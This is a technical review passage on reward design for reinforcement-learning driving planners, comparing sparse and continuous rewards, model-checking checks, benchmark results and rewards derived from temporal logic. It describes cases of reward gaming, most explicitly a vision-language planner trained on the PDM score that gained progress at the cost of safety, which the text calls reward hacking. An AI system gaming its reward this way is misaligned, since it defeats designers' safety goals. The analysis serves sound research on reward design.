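Cornelisse and colleagues use a purely sparse reward of 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Cars continue after a crash, so a car that collides once and then reaches the goal gets 0.25, while a parked car gets 0. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for success and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these amounts alone, the indifference point, the collision probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected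 reward, is 71 percent for vehicles and 63 percent for pedestrians and cyclists. The paper's additional rewards for speed and progress raise both figures.

| Reward | Success | Crash | Parked | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, C = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 75% |
| Tartu, C = 1, crash at 10 m/s | 2 | −1 | 0 | 67% |
| CaRL on CARLA | 100 | 49 | 0 | none |
| CaRL on nuPlan | 100 | 49.6 | 60 | 79% |
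| Cornelisse and colleagues, crash and then arrival | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | none |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, vehicle crash, end rewards only | 25 | −10 | 0 | 71% |

By this measure, the newer rewards are hardly stricter than the ones in Knox's review, but the policies trained on them crash far less often than the indifference points would allow. In 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues' agents reached their goals 99.8 percent of the time, and 0.44 percent collided. In most of these scenes, a car can presumably reach its goal without colliding, and avoiding the collision adds 0.75 to its reward.

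That collision rate is still far higher than that of human drivers. Each scene lasts at most nine seconds, so the rate amounts to at least one collision for every 34 minutes of driving. A designer can reasonably train with a lenient reward, but shouldn't use the same reward to decide whether the finished planner is safe enough to drive.

### Searching for exceptions with a model checker

Manual checks cover only the drives that somebody thought to write down, and a designer could easily overlook the left-turn car that drives on and crashes at the last moment. A model checker is a program that searches more thoroughly, exploring every state a model can reach to determine whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the checker can return a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

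*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) applies the model checker UPPAAL to driving rewards. The reward is an automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. Each state determines which of the running totals for safety, progress and comfort rise or fall.

In the normal state, all three totals rise steadily. If the car gets too close to an obstacle, the automaton switches to a state in which the safety total falls and the other two stay constant, so the car can't earn progress or comfort rewards by driving dangerously. Another state lowers the progress total when the car moves away from its goal, and another lowers the comfort total when the car accelerates or turns too hard. Safety has priority over progress, and progress over comfort.

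Gu gives four example queries for the model checker. Each describes something that must hold in every state the car and the automaton can reach:

| Situation | What must hold |
|---|---|
| The car is too close to an obstacle | The automaton is in the state that lowers the safety total |
| The car is safe but moving away from its goal | The automaton is in the state that lowers the progress total |
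| The car is safe and making progress, but accelerating or turning too hard | The automaton is in the state that lowers the comfort total |
| The automaton is in the unsafe state | The weighted sum of the three totals is zero or less |

The first three catch programming mistakes. The last one tests whether other rewards can offset unsafe behavior:

$$w_1 R_{\text{safety}}+w_2 R_{\text{comfort}}+w_3 R_{\text{progress}}\le 0$$

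This condition is hard to meet. Suppose the car drives normally until each total has reached 10 and then gets too close to another vehicle. If the totals carry over and the weights are all 1, the sum is 30 and the query fails. A larger safety weight would increase the sum, because the safety total is also positive. The designer would have to change the rules, for example by subtracting a large amount as soon as the car enters the unsafe state.

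The collision rule in Gu's example, which divides the safety total by a large number such as 100, is worth checking separately. It reduces a total of 50 to 0.5 but raises a total of −50 to −0.5, so a car that has already driven dangerously for a while would gain from crashing.

Gu also used the queries to choose the weights for an ordinary reward function. The queries ran in less than 20 seconds and showed that accumulated progress rewards could exceed the penalty for unsafe situations. Two further queries, which together took less than three seconds, check whether the model contains any safe path and whether a safe path reaches the goal. If either check fails, changing the reward can't help, and the designer has to change the available actions, the time limit or how often the car makes decisions.

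In the experiment, the car had to turn left at a single intersection and reach a goal area. Gu trained it with either the automaton or the ordinary reward function, using Q-learning, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Some runs also used a shield, which here restricted the car to actions the model checker had shown to be safe.

| Reward | Shield | Learning episodes | Learning time |
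|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | no | 20 | 15.1 s |
| Ordinary function | no | 500 | 310.8 s |
| Automaton | yes | 20 | 15.1 s |
| Ordinary function | yes | 20 | 16.0 s |

The automaton reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 25 without a shield, but made almost no difference with one. Computing the shield took another 34.8 seconds. The automaton may therefore have helped learning mainly by steering the car away from unsafe states, which the shield does anyway. The results cover only one scenario and don't include the variation between repeated runs. They also don't separate the effect of the automaton's structure from that of the rewards and weights, which Gu set by hand.

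The guarantees apply only to the model. Its obstacles follow fixed paths and don't react to the car, and it represents positions and speeds as rounded numbers at fixed intervals. When Gu rounded more coarsely and let the car sense its surroundings less often, simulated cars came closer to an obstacle than the safe distance even with the shield. Finer rounding and more frequent sensing prevented this in 100 simulations, but they increase the number of states the model checker must explore. In earlier experiments with the same tool, the time to compute a shield grew exponentially with the length of the drive.

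A model checker therefore can't search every state that PufferDrive's 1,848 observed numbers can describe, but it can search a small model of one maneuver. For the left turn, the car's position, speed and running return would be enough to find the case where the car drives past the turn, crashes at the last moment and still scores higher than the car that waited.

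## What happened when the mix was varied

Adding up returns on paper shows which drives score highest under a reward, but not what a planner will learn from it. To find that out, researchers have to train planners that differ only in their reward. Most comparisons so far changed something else as well, and in one of them, changing a single training setting reversed the result.

### A larger batch reversed the ranking

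Jaeger and colleagues compared Roach's reward, which adds up terms for target speed, lane position and heading, with CaRL's reward, which multiplies route progress by penalty factors. They trained planners with PPO for 10 million steps in CARLA and tested them on 36 routes of one to two kilometers. Each route had 5 to 21 dangerous situations, with other traffic driving at up to 80 km/h. For each setting, they trained five planners with different random seeds and tested each three times.

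They also varied the size of the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps PPO averages over for each update. The table gives the average driving score and the standard deviation across training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At 256, the usual size, Roach's more detailed reward looks clearly better. At 1,024 it fails almost completely.

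The planners that scored 2 stood still on many routes, which Roach's formula helps to explain. On a clear road, a car standing in the center of its lane earns 0 per step. A car driving at the target speed but 2 meters off center also earns 0, or less if its heading is wrong. A planner that can accelerate but not steer therefore earns less than one that stands still, even before it crashes. At the end of training, the planner had started to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. CaRL's reward also gives nothing for standing still, but it rewards clumsy driving as long as the car makes progress in its own lane, and its crash penalty is too small to keep an unskilled planner from driving.

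It is less clear why the mini-batch size should matter. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that averaging over more steps makes the updates smoother, so training is more likely to get stuck in a local optimum that noisier updates might have escaped.

The number of updates may also have affected the results. The researchers enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as many steps before each round of updates, but kept the number of updates per round the same. Over 10 million steps, this reduced the total from about 156,000 updates to 39,000, and Roach's planner may have needed more updates to learn to steer. This could explain part of Roach's collapse, but not why CaRL's reward did better with the larger mini-batch.

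The experiment shows that CaRL's reward works with large mini-batches, which is useful because they let many simulators supply data to one training run. It doesn't show that CaRL's reward is better when each reward gets the mini-batch size that suits it. The two rewards' best scores are 34 and 38, and this difference could be chance because its standard error is about 3.4.

The reward that Jaeger and colleagues call simple is continuous, not sparse, because the planner receives it for progress at every step. They therefore compare two continuous rewards, one for matching a hand-written ideal and one for getting closer to the destination. The result may also depend on the algorithm. PPO learns from rewards added up over many steps, and the researchers suspect that their reward would be harder to learn from with Soft Actor-Critic, which relies more on predictions from one step to the next.

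### What 300 million steps added

The larger mini-batches allowed Jaeger and colleagues to train with 128 simulators at once. They trained CaRL for 300 million steps in a week on one machine with eight graphics processors, using a mini-batch of 16,384. CaRL reached a driving score of 64.

They had made several other changes since the comparison with Roach's reward. The table lists them in order, and each row includes the changes above it.

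| Change | Driving score |
|---|---|
| CaRL's reward, mini-batch of 1,024 | 38 |
| Three passes over each batch instead of four | 40 |
| Normalization layers in the network | 42 |
| Extra information for the critic | 41 |
| No action distributions with peaks at the extremes | 41 |
| Wider view, with the route visible only at intersections | 31 |
| 300 million steps, mini-batch of 16,384 | 64 |

The wider view extends 78 meters ahead instead of 30, and 50 meters behind instead of 8. It reduced the rate of collisions with vehicles by about a third, but the planner took more wrong turns, and route completion fell from 94 to 63 percent. Longer training brought route completion back up to 82 percent. The researchers consider the wider view necessary for scores above 50, because a planner with the narrow view can't see fast vehicles in time.

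CaRL's final score is 42 points above the 22 that Roach scored with its original settings, but the reward can explain only part of this gap. Roach had a thirtieth of the training data and the narrow view, and better PPO settings alone raised its score to 34. The researchers did not train Roach's reward for 300 million steps with a small mini-batch, so nobody knows what it would have scored.

A rule-based planner called PDM-Lite scored 73 on the same routes, but it has an unrealistic advantage because it has advance information about which type of dangerous situation is coming and special rules for some types. It completed every route, at an average of 12.5 km/h compared with CaRL's 16.4. A planner trained to imitate PDM-Lite scored 62, two points below CaRL. Most of CaRL's failures came from missing highway exits or from being hit from behind by a car running a red light, a collision that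 CARLA counts as the planner's fault.

On nuPlan, CaRL trained for 500 million steps and scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic. The best earlier planner based only on learning scored 89.6 and 82.7. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates 15 simple proposals and follows the best one, scored 92.8 and 92.1.

The version whose additive reward copies nuPlan's weights scored 93.9 and 93.1, higher than PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. It also trained for twice as many steps, so the reward may not explain the whole improvement. With replayed traffic, the score rose by 2.6 points, but the subscore for avoiding at-fault collisions hardly changed, from 97.4 to 97.2. Comfort rose from 89.1 to 97.1 and, with a weight of 2 out of 16, accounts for about 1 point of the gain.

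### Event rewards in self-play

Distelzweig and colleagues came closer to comparing a sparse reward with a mixed one. They trained two self-play planners with identical networks in PufferDrive, each for 100 billion steps. One learned from a simple reward for events alone, and the other from a complex reward that adds continuous terms.

| Term | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 1 | 1 |
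| Collision, plus 0.1 per m/s of speed | 0.5 | 3 |
| Leaving the road | 0.5 | 3 |
| Each comfort limit exceeded, per step | 0 | 0.05 |
| Weight on lane alignment | 0 | 0.025 |
| Weight on lane centering | 0 | 0.0038 |

The complex reward also has small terms for moving, reversing and time, but its larger collision penalty is a bigger problem for the comparison. At 10 m/s, the penalty for a crash is 1.5 under the simple reward and 4 under the complex one, so any difference between the planners could come from the larger penalty instead of the continuous terms.

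The researchers tested both planners throughout training on 1,000 crowded scenes from Waymo's recordings. Both planners rarely hit copies of themselves. When the other cars followed the car-following rule instead, the simple-reward planner's rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times as high, and it did not fall steadily as training continued. The gap was even larger for the complex-reward planner. The planner did not learn to deal with unfamiliar drivers from either the continuous terms or the heavier penalties.

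The simple-reward planner's results depend heavily on the kind of drivers in the surrounding traffic. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers in the table all use the same reward-conditioned policy, with a different setting for each.

| Other vehicles | At-fault collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the planner | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Normal drivers | 3.4% | 88.8% |
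| Car-following rule | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Model that imitates human drivers | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Replayed human drives | 21.2% | 63.7% |

Surprisingly, the planner caused more than six times as many collisions among cautious drivers as among aggressive ones, probably because the aggressive drivers resemble the planner. Their reward has a collision weight of 0.2 and no comfort penalty, which is close to the simple reward, so they behave roughly like the drivers the planner encountered in training. Cautious drivers hesitate where copies of the planner would have kept going.

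Replayed vehicles can't react, so some collisions are hard to avoid, even though the figures include only those that the planner caused. PDM-Closed caused collisions in 3.1 percent of the same scenes, but it reached its goal in only 21 percent of them, and a car that spends most of a scene waiting has few chances to collide with anything.

Changing other terms in the reward-conditioned policy can also affect safety when the collision weight stays the same. The normal and cautious settings both have a collision weight of 3, but the cautious one doubles the comfort penalty, puts more weight on lane position and counts a goal as reached only if the car arrives below 5 m/s, rather than below 20 m/s. In tests among vehicles using the car-following rule, the planner with the cautious setting collided slightly more often, which the researchers attribute to hesitation in dense traffic.

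### Comfort without a comfort term

Distelzweig and colleagues also trained a planner on nuPlan's maps with the simple reward and tested it in nuPlan's reactive traffic.

| nuPlan subscore | Simple reward | PDM-Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 92 | 90 |
| No at-fault collision | 91 | 98 |
| Time to collision | 63 | 94 |
| Comfort | 39 | 95 |
| Overall score | 67 | 92 |

The planner made good progress but drove roughly and left small gaps, as one might expect from a reward with no term for comfort or distance. However, the table compares a learned planner with a rule-based one, and the researchers report no nuPlan result for the complex reward, so these results don't isolate the reward's effect. Limiting the planner to seven fixed accelerations, one of which it picks every 0.1 seconds, may also contribute to the rough ride.

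A separate test, which compares the movement of simulated cars with that of recorded human drivers, supports the idea that the richer reward helps, though not by much. On the speed and acceleration part of the test, the simple-reward planner scored 0.18, the reward-conditioned policy scored between 0.24 and 0.27, and the human recordings scored 0.50. The aggressive setting scored highest of the conditioned settings even though its comfort weight is zero, so the comfort penalty can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the network learned smoother driving from the other settings and kept some of it.

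The researchers also tried applying the missing criteria while the car drives. In their hybrid planner, PDM-Closed drives whenever at least one of its 15 proposals gets a score above zero. If none does, the planner takes the eight most probable actions from the simple-reward policy, simulates each for one second, scores the results for safety, progress, comfort and lane position, and picks the best.

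In the crowded scenes with the car-following rule, the hybrid reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0 to 0.5 percent and raised comfort from 28 to 46. The share of goals reached fell from 80 to 67 percent because the rule-based part drives more timidly. With replayed traffic, at-fault collisions fell only from 21.2 to 14.6 percent. The one-second simulation assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity, which limits how well it predicts their movements. The hybrid shows that a designer can leave an outcome out of the training reward if another component handles it during the drive.

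### What the planner pays attention to

Two planners can succeed equally often and still rely on different information. Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, looked for such differences in three planners trained with Soft Actor-Critic on Waymo's recordings. The planners share a network design that takes in 280 items, including 200 points of road, 40 items for nearby road users and 10 points along the route. The network gives each item an attention weight, which controls how much it contributes to the next stage of processing, and the weights add up to 100 percent.

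The three rewards build on each other:

- The basic reward subtracts 1 for a collision, for leaving the road and for running a red light.
- The minimal reward also adds 0.2 for each step with progress and subtracts 0.2 for each step off the route.
- The complete reward also includes comfort, the speed limit and a continuous penalty that starts when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds.

| Reward | Accuracy in the benchmark | Attention to the route | Attention to the road |
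|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.7% | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal | 97.3% | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Complete | 97.4% | 16.4% | 52.1% |

The accuracies are nearly the same, but the attention weights differ a lot. It makes sense that a planner attends more to the route once the reward depends on following it. Under the complete reward, attention to the route falls by half although the route terms are unchanged, because the added terms make other information useful and total attention is fixed. The road's share rises by more than 9 percentage points, while the share for other road users rises only from 4.2 to 5.6 percent.

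Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that the time-to-collision penalty makes a planner attend to other vehicles even when nothing dangerous is happening. In 16 of 26 suitable scenes, the complete-reward planner gave other road users more attention during calm periods than the minimal-reward planner did. That is weak evidence, since 26 coin tosses produce at least 16 heads about one time in six. They report that attention was 151 percent higher on average, but this average covers only the 16 scenes where it was higher.

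There is better evidence that attention rises with danger during a drive. For the complete-reward planner, the correlation within a scene between collision risk and attention to other road users averaged 0.29. Pooling the steps of all scenes gives a misleading 0.09, because the baseline level of attention to road users differs between scenes. In one scene the correlation was 0.61 for the complete-reward planner and −0.39 for the minimal-reward planner, whose attention to other road users fell as the danger grew.

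The study has other limits. The researchers examined the basic-reward planner in only three scenes, and it crashed in two of them, so the scenes were not typical for a planner with 96.7 percent accuracy. They analyzed one trained planner per reward, and the complete reward adds three terms at once, so its effects may not come from the time-to-collision penalty. Attention weights also don't prove that a planner uses the information. A more direct test would be to hide an item and check whether the car drives differently, as the Tartu researchers did with stop lines.

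### Training on a benchmark's own score

Some designers use a benchmark's score as the reward instead of writing their own. The PDM score is convenient for planners that work from camera images because a program can calculate it for any proposed trajectory in a recorded scene.

*CAR-VLA* used it to fine-tune a vision-language model that had first learned to imitate human drives. The full reward gives the PDM score a weight of 0.7, the geometry of the trajectory's end 0.2, and the model's written reasoning 0.1. If the output has the wrong format, the whole reward is zero. The table shows the results as the researchers added the terms, with the extended PDM score in the last column.

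| Training | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.6 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| PDM score and format | 97.1 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 93.5 | 87.2 |
| Plus trajectory end | 98.4 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 88.2 | 89.7 |
| Plus reasoning | 98.5 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 90.3 |

With only the PDM score and the format check as rewards, the planner made more progress but drove less safely, as described earlier. It made more progress than human drivers, who score 87.4 for progress on the same test set, while its shortfall in the collision subscore rose from 1.4 to 2.9 points. This is a mild form of reward hacking, since no designer wants extra progress in exchange for less safety.

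The weights in the PDM score explain how this can happen even though a collision sets the score to zero. Progress makes up 5/12 of the weighted average, so 7.2 more points of progress add about 3.0 points in scenes where the planner passes the safety checks. The additional failures subtract about 1.5 points for collisions, 1.1 for leaving the drivable area and 0.5 for time to collision, which roughly cancels the gain. In the extended score, progress has a weight of only 5/16, so the same increase in progress adds about 2.3 points and the planner's overall score falls. These are rough sums from average subscores, but they suggest that part of the decline came from training on one score and testing on another.

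The trajectory-endpoint term comes from a family of measures that compare the planned end position with the human driver's. It probably helped by pulling the planner back toward human driving, which would also explain why progress fell to nearly the human level. The reasoning term added another 0.6 points, which is a small gain given that the training runs were not repeated.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, went further and trained a planner, ZTRS, on the extended PDM score without showing it what a human did in each scene. ZTRS chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 four-second trajectories, which the researchers obtained by grouping recorded drives. They calculated the score of every trajectory in every training scene, so each update can use the whole list $\mathcal A$:

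$$g=\sum_{a\in\mathcal A}\Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability of choosing trajectory $a$ in scene $s$, and $\Psi$ is its score relative to the average. Every update raises the probability of good trajectories and lowers that of bad ones, so training doesn't depend on finding a rare good trajectory by chance. This works because the planner makes a single choice from a finite list and the recorded traffic doesn't react to that choice.

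Li and colleagues then trained versions of ZTRS with only some parts of the reward. The safety group of reward terms includes collisions, road and traffic-light rules, time to collision and lane keeping.

| Reward | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress | Comfort | Consistency between plans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 96.3 | 63.3 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
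| Plus progress | 98.4 | 97.8 | 83.8 | 96.0 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
| Plus comfort | 97.8 | 97.0 | 84.1 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

Adding a progress reward also made the ride much more comfortable, although this version had no comfort reward. With safety alone, many trajectories in the list probably get the same perfect score, so the reward doesn't favor smooth ones. Rewarding progress breaks many of these ties in favor of steady driving along the route.

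Adding the comfort term produced the best total score but the worst collision subscore. The shortfall in that subscore grew from 1.4 points with safety alone to 2.2 with the full reward. A designer who treats collision avoidance as a constraint might well prefer the version with a total of 82.4.

The training method mattered more than the comfort terms. With the full reward, two training runs of ZTRS scored 85.3 and 85.5. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that learns from sampled trajectories, scored 75.0 and 72.6 with the same reward terms. Training the planner to imitate the highest-scoring trajectory in each scene gave a score of 76.7. Imitation treats all other trajectories as wrong, even though many are nearly as good as the best one.

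A four-second trajectory among replayed vehicles is a limited test of driving, so the researchers also ran ZTRS in HUGSIM, a simulator where each decision affects what the planner sees next. Without further training, it scored 32.9, compared with 28.2 for a similar planner that had learned from human drives. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 28.9 for ZTRS, which would reduce its lead to 0.7 points. With either score, ZTRS was far from reliable, completing an average of 75 percent of the route in the easy scenarios and 20 percent in the extreme ones, where other vehicles drive aggressively.

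### How the test changes the ranking

Which planner looks better can depend on the test. The table gives the overall scores of three planners from Distelzweig and colleagues, with the other vehicles controlled by a car-following rule. The nuPlan and interPlan scores use a different formula from the Waymo scores, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Test | PDM-Closed | Simple reward | Hybrid |
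|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, mostly ordinary driving | 92.1 | 67.2 | 92.5 |
| interPlan, 80 difficult scenes designed by hand | 41.7 | 42.1 | 43.2 |
| Waymo, random scenes | 63.7 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| Waymo, crowded scenes | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |

PDM-Closed can't change lanes. This matters little in ordinary driving, but in the crowded scenes it often waits for a gap that never opens. The simple-reward planner drives roughly but assertively, and it scores nearly twice as high in those scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a planner can do well on the nuPlan test just by following the lane and checking for collisions. CaRL's scores above 90 are therefore weak evidence that it can negotiate with other drivers.

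More training helped when the training traffic resembled the test. CaRL's training covered CARLA's test towns and the same seven types of dangerous situation, whereas the self-play planners in BehaviorBench, the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues, faced unfamiliar drivers in testing. The number of training steps is also a poor way to compare projects. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, the version of CaRL with the copied weights scored 93.1 after a billion steps, close to the 93.8 that Gigaflow reached after about a trillion steps without training on nuPlan's recordings. Jaeger and colleagues estimate that the two needed similar amounts of computing because Gigaflow's simulator is much faster.

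None of these experiments isolates the effect of adding continuous terms to a sparse reward. BehaviorBench comes closest, but its two rewards also have different collision penalties. A cleaner experiment would keep the penalties and bonuses for events fixed, add one continuous term at a time, and tune the mini-batch size separately for each reward. It would then test every planner in traffic that none had trained with, and report collisions, arrivals and comfort separately, because a single score can rise while collisions become more common.

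## What a high return says about the requirements

During training, designers mostly watch a single score, the average return. The terms in the reward determine how much designers can learn from it about collisions and completed turns.

The clearest case is a reward with one term, −1 for a collision, in episodes that end at the first collision. Without discounting, a drive returns −1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't, so

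$$\mathbb{E}[G]=-P(\text{collision})$$

If the only reward is −1 for a collision and a collision ends the drive, an average return of −0.02 means the planner crashes in 2 percent of its drives. If drives continue after a collision, the average return is minus the average number of collisions per drive.

Adding other terms destroys this reading. With C = 1, two very different planners get the same average return in the left turn:

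| Completes the turn | Crashes | Waits | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.1 |
| 73.3% | 0% | 26.7% | 0.733 × 1.5 = 1.1 |

If these three outcomes were the only possible ones, the return would at least put a ceiling on the crash probability $p$. Each crash returns C + 1 less than a completed turn, so

$$p\le\frac{1.5-\mathbb{E}[G]}{C+1}$$

An average return of 1.1 means the crash probability is at most 20 percent, and an average of 1.49 means it is at most 0.5 percent. Confirming a crash rate of one in a million would require an average within 0.000002 of the maximum. One step of hard acceleration in every 5,000 drives lowers the average by that much. A larger C makes the return more informative about crashes, but it also makes the average harder to measure when crashes are rare.

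At the left turn, a car can also drive past the turn, which gets 2.0, or drive past it and crash at the last moment, which gets 0.99. A planner that drives past without crashing in 11 percent of drives and crashes in the other 89 percent also averages 1.1 without ever completing a turn.

The program therefore has to log events separately from the reward. For each drive, it should record whether the car collided, whether it finished in time and how hard it accelerated, using definitions that stay the same when the designer changes the reward. Totals for each reward term can't fully replace these records. Under the Tartu collision penalty with C = 1, for example, three crashes at 10 m/s and six at a standstill both total −6. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) keeps the two separate at an intersection, training with −1 for a collision and +1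 for reaching the goal but comparing policies by collision rate and average time taken.

Discounting distorts the return even when the reward has only a collision term, because later crashes count for less. With γ = 0.99, a planner that crashes in 10 percent of drives at step 50 has an average discounted return of −0.061. A planner that crashes in 30 percent of drives at step 200 has a higher return, −0.040, although it crashes three times as often.

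### Rewards derived from a formal requirement

Instead of choosing terms and weights, a designer can write the requirement in a formal language and let a program derive the reward. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe linear temporal logic, the most common such language. Its basic statements are true or false at each moment, such as "the car is colliding". Formulas combine them with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators for time such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". "Never collide and eventually finish the turn" becomes

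$$\Box\,\neg\text{collision}\ \wedge\ \Diamond\,\text{finished}$$

A program can translate any formula of this kind into an automaton. Here three states are enough:

| Current state | After a collision | After completing the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | Failed | Finished |
| Finished | Failed | Finished |
| Failed | Failed | Failed |

A drive satisfies the requirement if the automaton reaches the accepting state, "Finished", and stays there. If the car completes the turn and then hits the vehicle ahead, the automaton moves to "Failed". This can't happen in the example because the episode ends when the car completes the turn.

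*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to train with such an automaton. The automaton runs alongside the simulator, the designer attaches rewards to its transitions, and an ordinary algorithm learns from those rewards. The planner receives the automaton's current state as an extra input, because the reward can depend on what happened earlier. For example, two cars may cross a junction at the same speed, but only one may have stopped at the stop sign first. Researchers call an automaton that gives out rewards a reward machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses one to express detailed traffic rules, and the automaton that Gu checked before training is similar.

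The simplest reward is 1 if the left turn ends in "Finished" and 0 otherwise. This sparse reward has no weights to tune. Without discounting, its average return equals the probability that the planner meets the requirement.

That probability may still not be what the designer cares about. The planner that completes 80 percent of its turns and crashes in the rest now scores 0.8, while the one that never crashes scores 0.733. Because the formula joins the two requirements with "and", a crash and a timeout both return 0. The indifference point is therefore a 100 percent chance of crashing, and at any lower chance the planner scores higher by going than by waiting. A designer who considers crashes worse than timeouts has to state the two requirements separately and, for example, maximize completed turns subject to a limit on collisions.

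### Limits of the translation

Return no longer matches the probability of success once the training algorithm discounts rewards. Suppose one planner turns immediately and completes 90 percent of its turns, while another waits for a safer gap and completes all of them. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for finishing, the first planner gets the higher discounted return if the second takes 1.1 seconds longer. With γ = 0.999, the delay has to be about 10.5 seconds. A γ closer to 1 raises this threshold, but for any γ below 1, a long enough delay still gives the less reliable planner the higher return.

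Alur and colleagues proved that no choice of rewards can fix this in general. They consider a learner that is given the possible states and actions but not the transition probabilities. For any discounted reward designed for "eventually reach the goal", there are transition probabilities under which the policy with the highest return is not the one most likely to reach the goal. Their counterexample has the same structure as the two planners, with one action that succeeds quickly but not always and another that always succeeds but can take arbitrarily long. The result holds even if the reward depends on the full history, and a similar proof covers "never collide".

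Using the long-run average reward per step avoids the problem for these two requirements. If the car earns 1 at every step after reaching its goal, an endless drive averages 1 no matter how late the car arrives. Alur and colleagues showed that average reward fails for requirements such as "return to this stop again and again", at least if the reward machine receives only true-or-false statements about the scene. They left open whether a machine with access to the full situation would work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that it does for every formula in linear temporal logic.

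For the left turn, a simpler solution is possible because of the 20-second limit. The undiscounted sum over 200 steps is exact, and a discount factor of 0.9999 comes close, since a reward at the last step keeps 98 percent of its value. With this factor, discounting can reverse the ranking of two planners only if their probabilities of success differ by less than two percentage points.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, found a separate limit, which concerns how much experience a learner needs. They proved that the number of steps needed to learn a policy that is probably close to the best one can be bounded, independently of the unknown probabilities, only for requirements that a program can decide within a fixed number of steps. This condition excludes "never collide" and "eventually finish the turn" but allows "finish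 the turn within 200 steps without colliding".

Their basic example has two possible worlds that differ only in which of two actions is right. At each step, the right action reaches the goal with probability $p$, the wrong one leads to permanent failure with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. A learner that has seen only uneventful steps has to guess. If it may fail to find a good policy with probability at most $\delta$, the number of steps it needs is

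$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

With $\delta$ at 10 percent, this is about 1,600 steps if $p$ is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know $p$, no fixed number of steps is always enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms and found that they needed more steps as $p$ fell.

A deadline helps because it makes rare events matter less. An event with a probability of one in a million per step happens in only 0.02 percent of 200-step drives, so a learner that never sees it can still be within 0.1 percentage points of the best policy. On an endless drive, the event is certain to happen eventually. But if the event is a crash, 0.02 percent means one crash in 5,000 drives, so the guarantee is useful only if the designer demands a very small error. Yang and colleagues describe other options, such as knowing the smallest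 probability in the environment or accepting a best-effort estimate that may be worthless. Their theorem is about worst cases, so a planner may still learn to drive well in a particular simulator.

### Measuring how well a requirement holds

An automaton that only accepts or rejects a drive treats a near miss the same as a wide gap. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related objection to true-or-false traffic rules, which can't allow for reasonable deviations such as briefly speeding to avoid an obstacle. It favors signal temporal logic, which adds measured quantities and time windows to temporal logic. A formula in this logic assigns each drive a number called its robustness. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) explains that a positive value implies that the requirement holds, and that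 the size of the value shows by how much it holds or fails.

The robustness of "the gap is at least 2 meters" at each moment is the gap minus 2. "And" takes the smaller of two robustness values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose the requirement for the left turn is "always stay at least 2 meters from other vehicles, and eventually get past the exit line". Both cars in the table end up 2 meters past the line, so the second part has a robustness of 2 for each. The table uses only five moments from each drive to keep the arithmetic short.

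| Drive | Gap minus 2 meters | Smallest | Robustness of the whole requirement | Average over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 4, −0.5, 3, 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.7 |
| B | 2, 1.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

Drive A violates the requirement by half a meter, and drive B satisfies it with a meter to spare. If the designer uses the gap value as a reward at every step, the training algorithm adds up the values, giving drive A 23.5 and drive B 8. The large gaps at the start and end of drive A outweigh the dangerous one in the middle, so the sign of the sum no longer shows whether the car kept the required distance.

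One fix is to reward only changes in the smallest value so far. Drive A then earns 10, −6, −4.5, 0 and 0, which add up to the correct −0.5. The planner needs the smallest value so far as an extra input, because the next reward depends on it.

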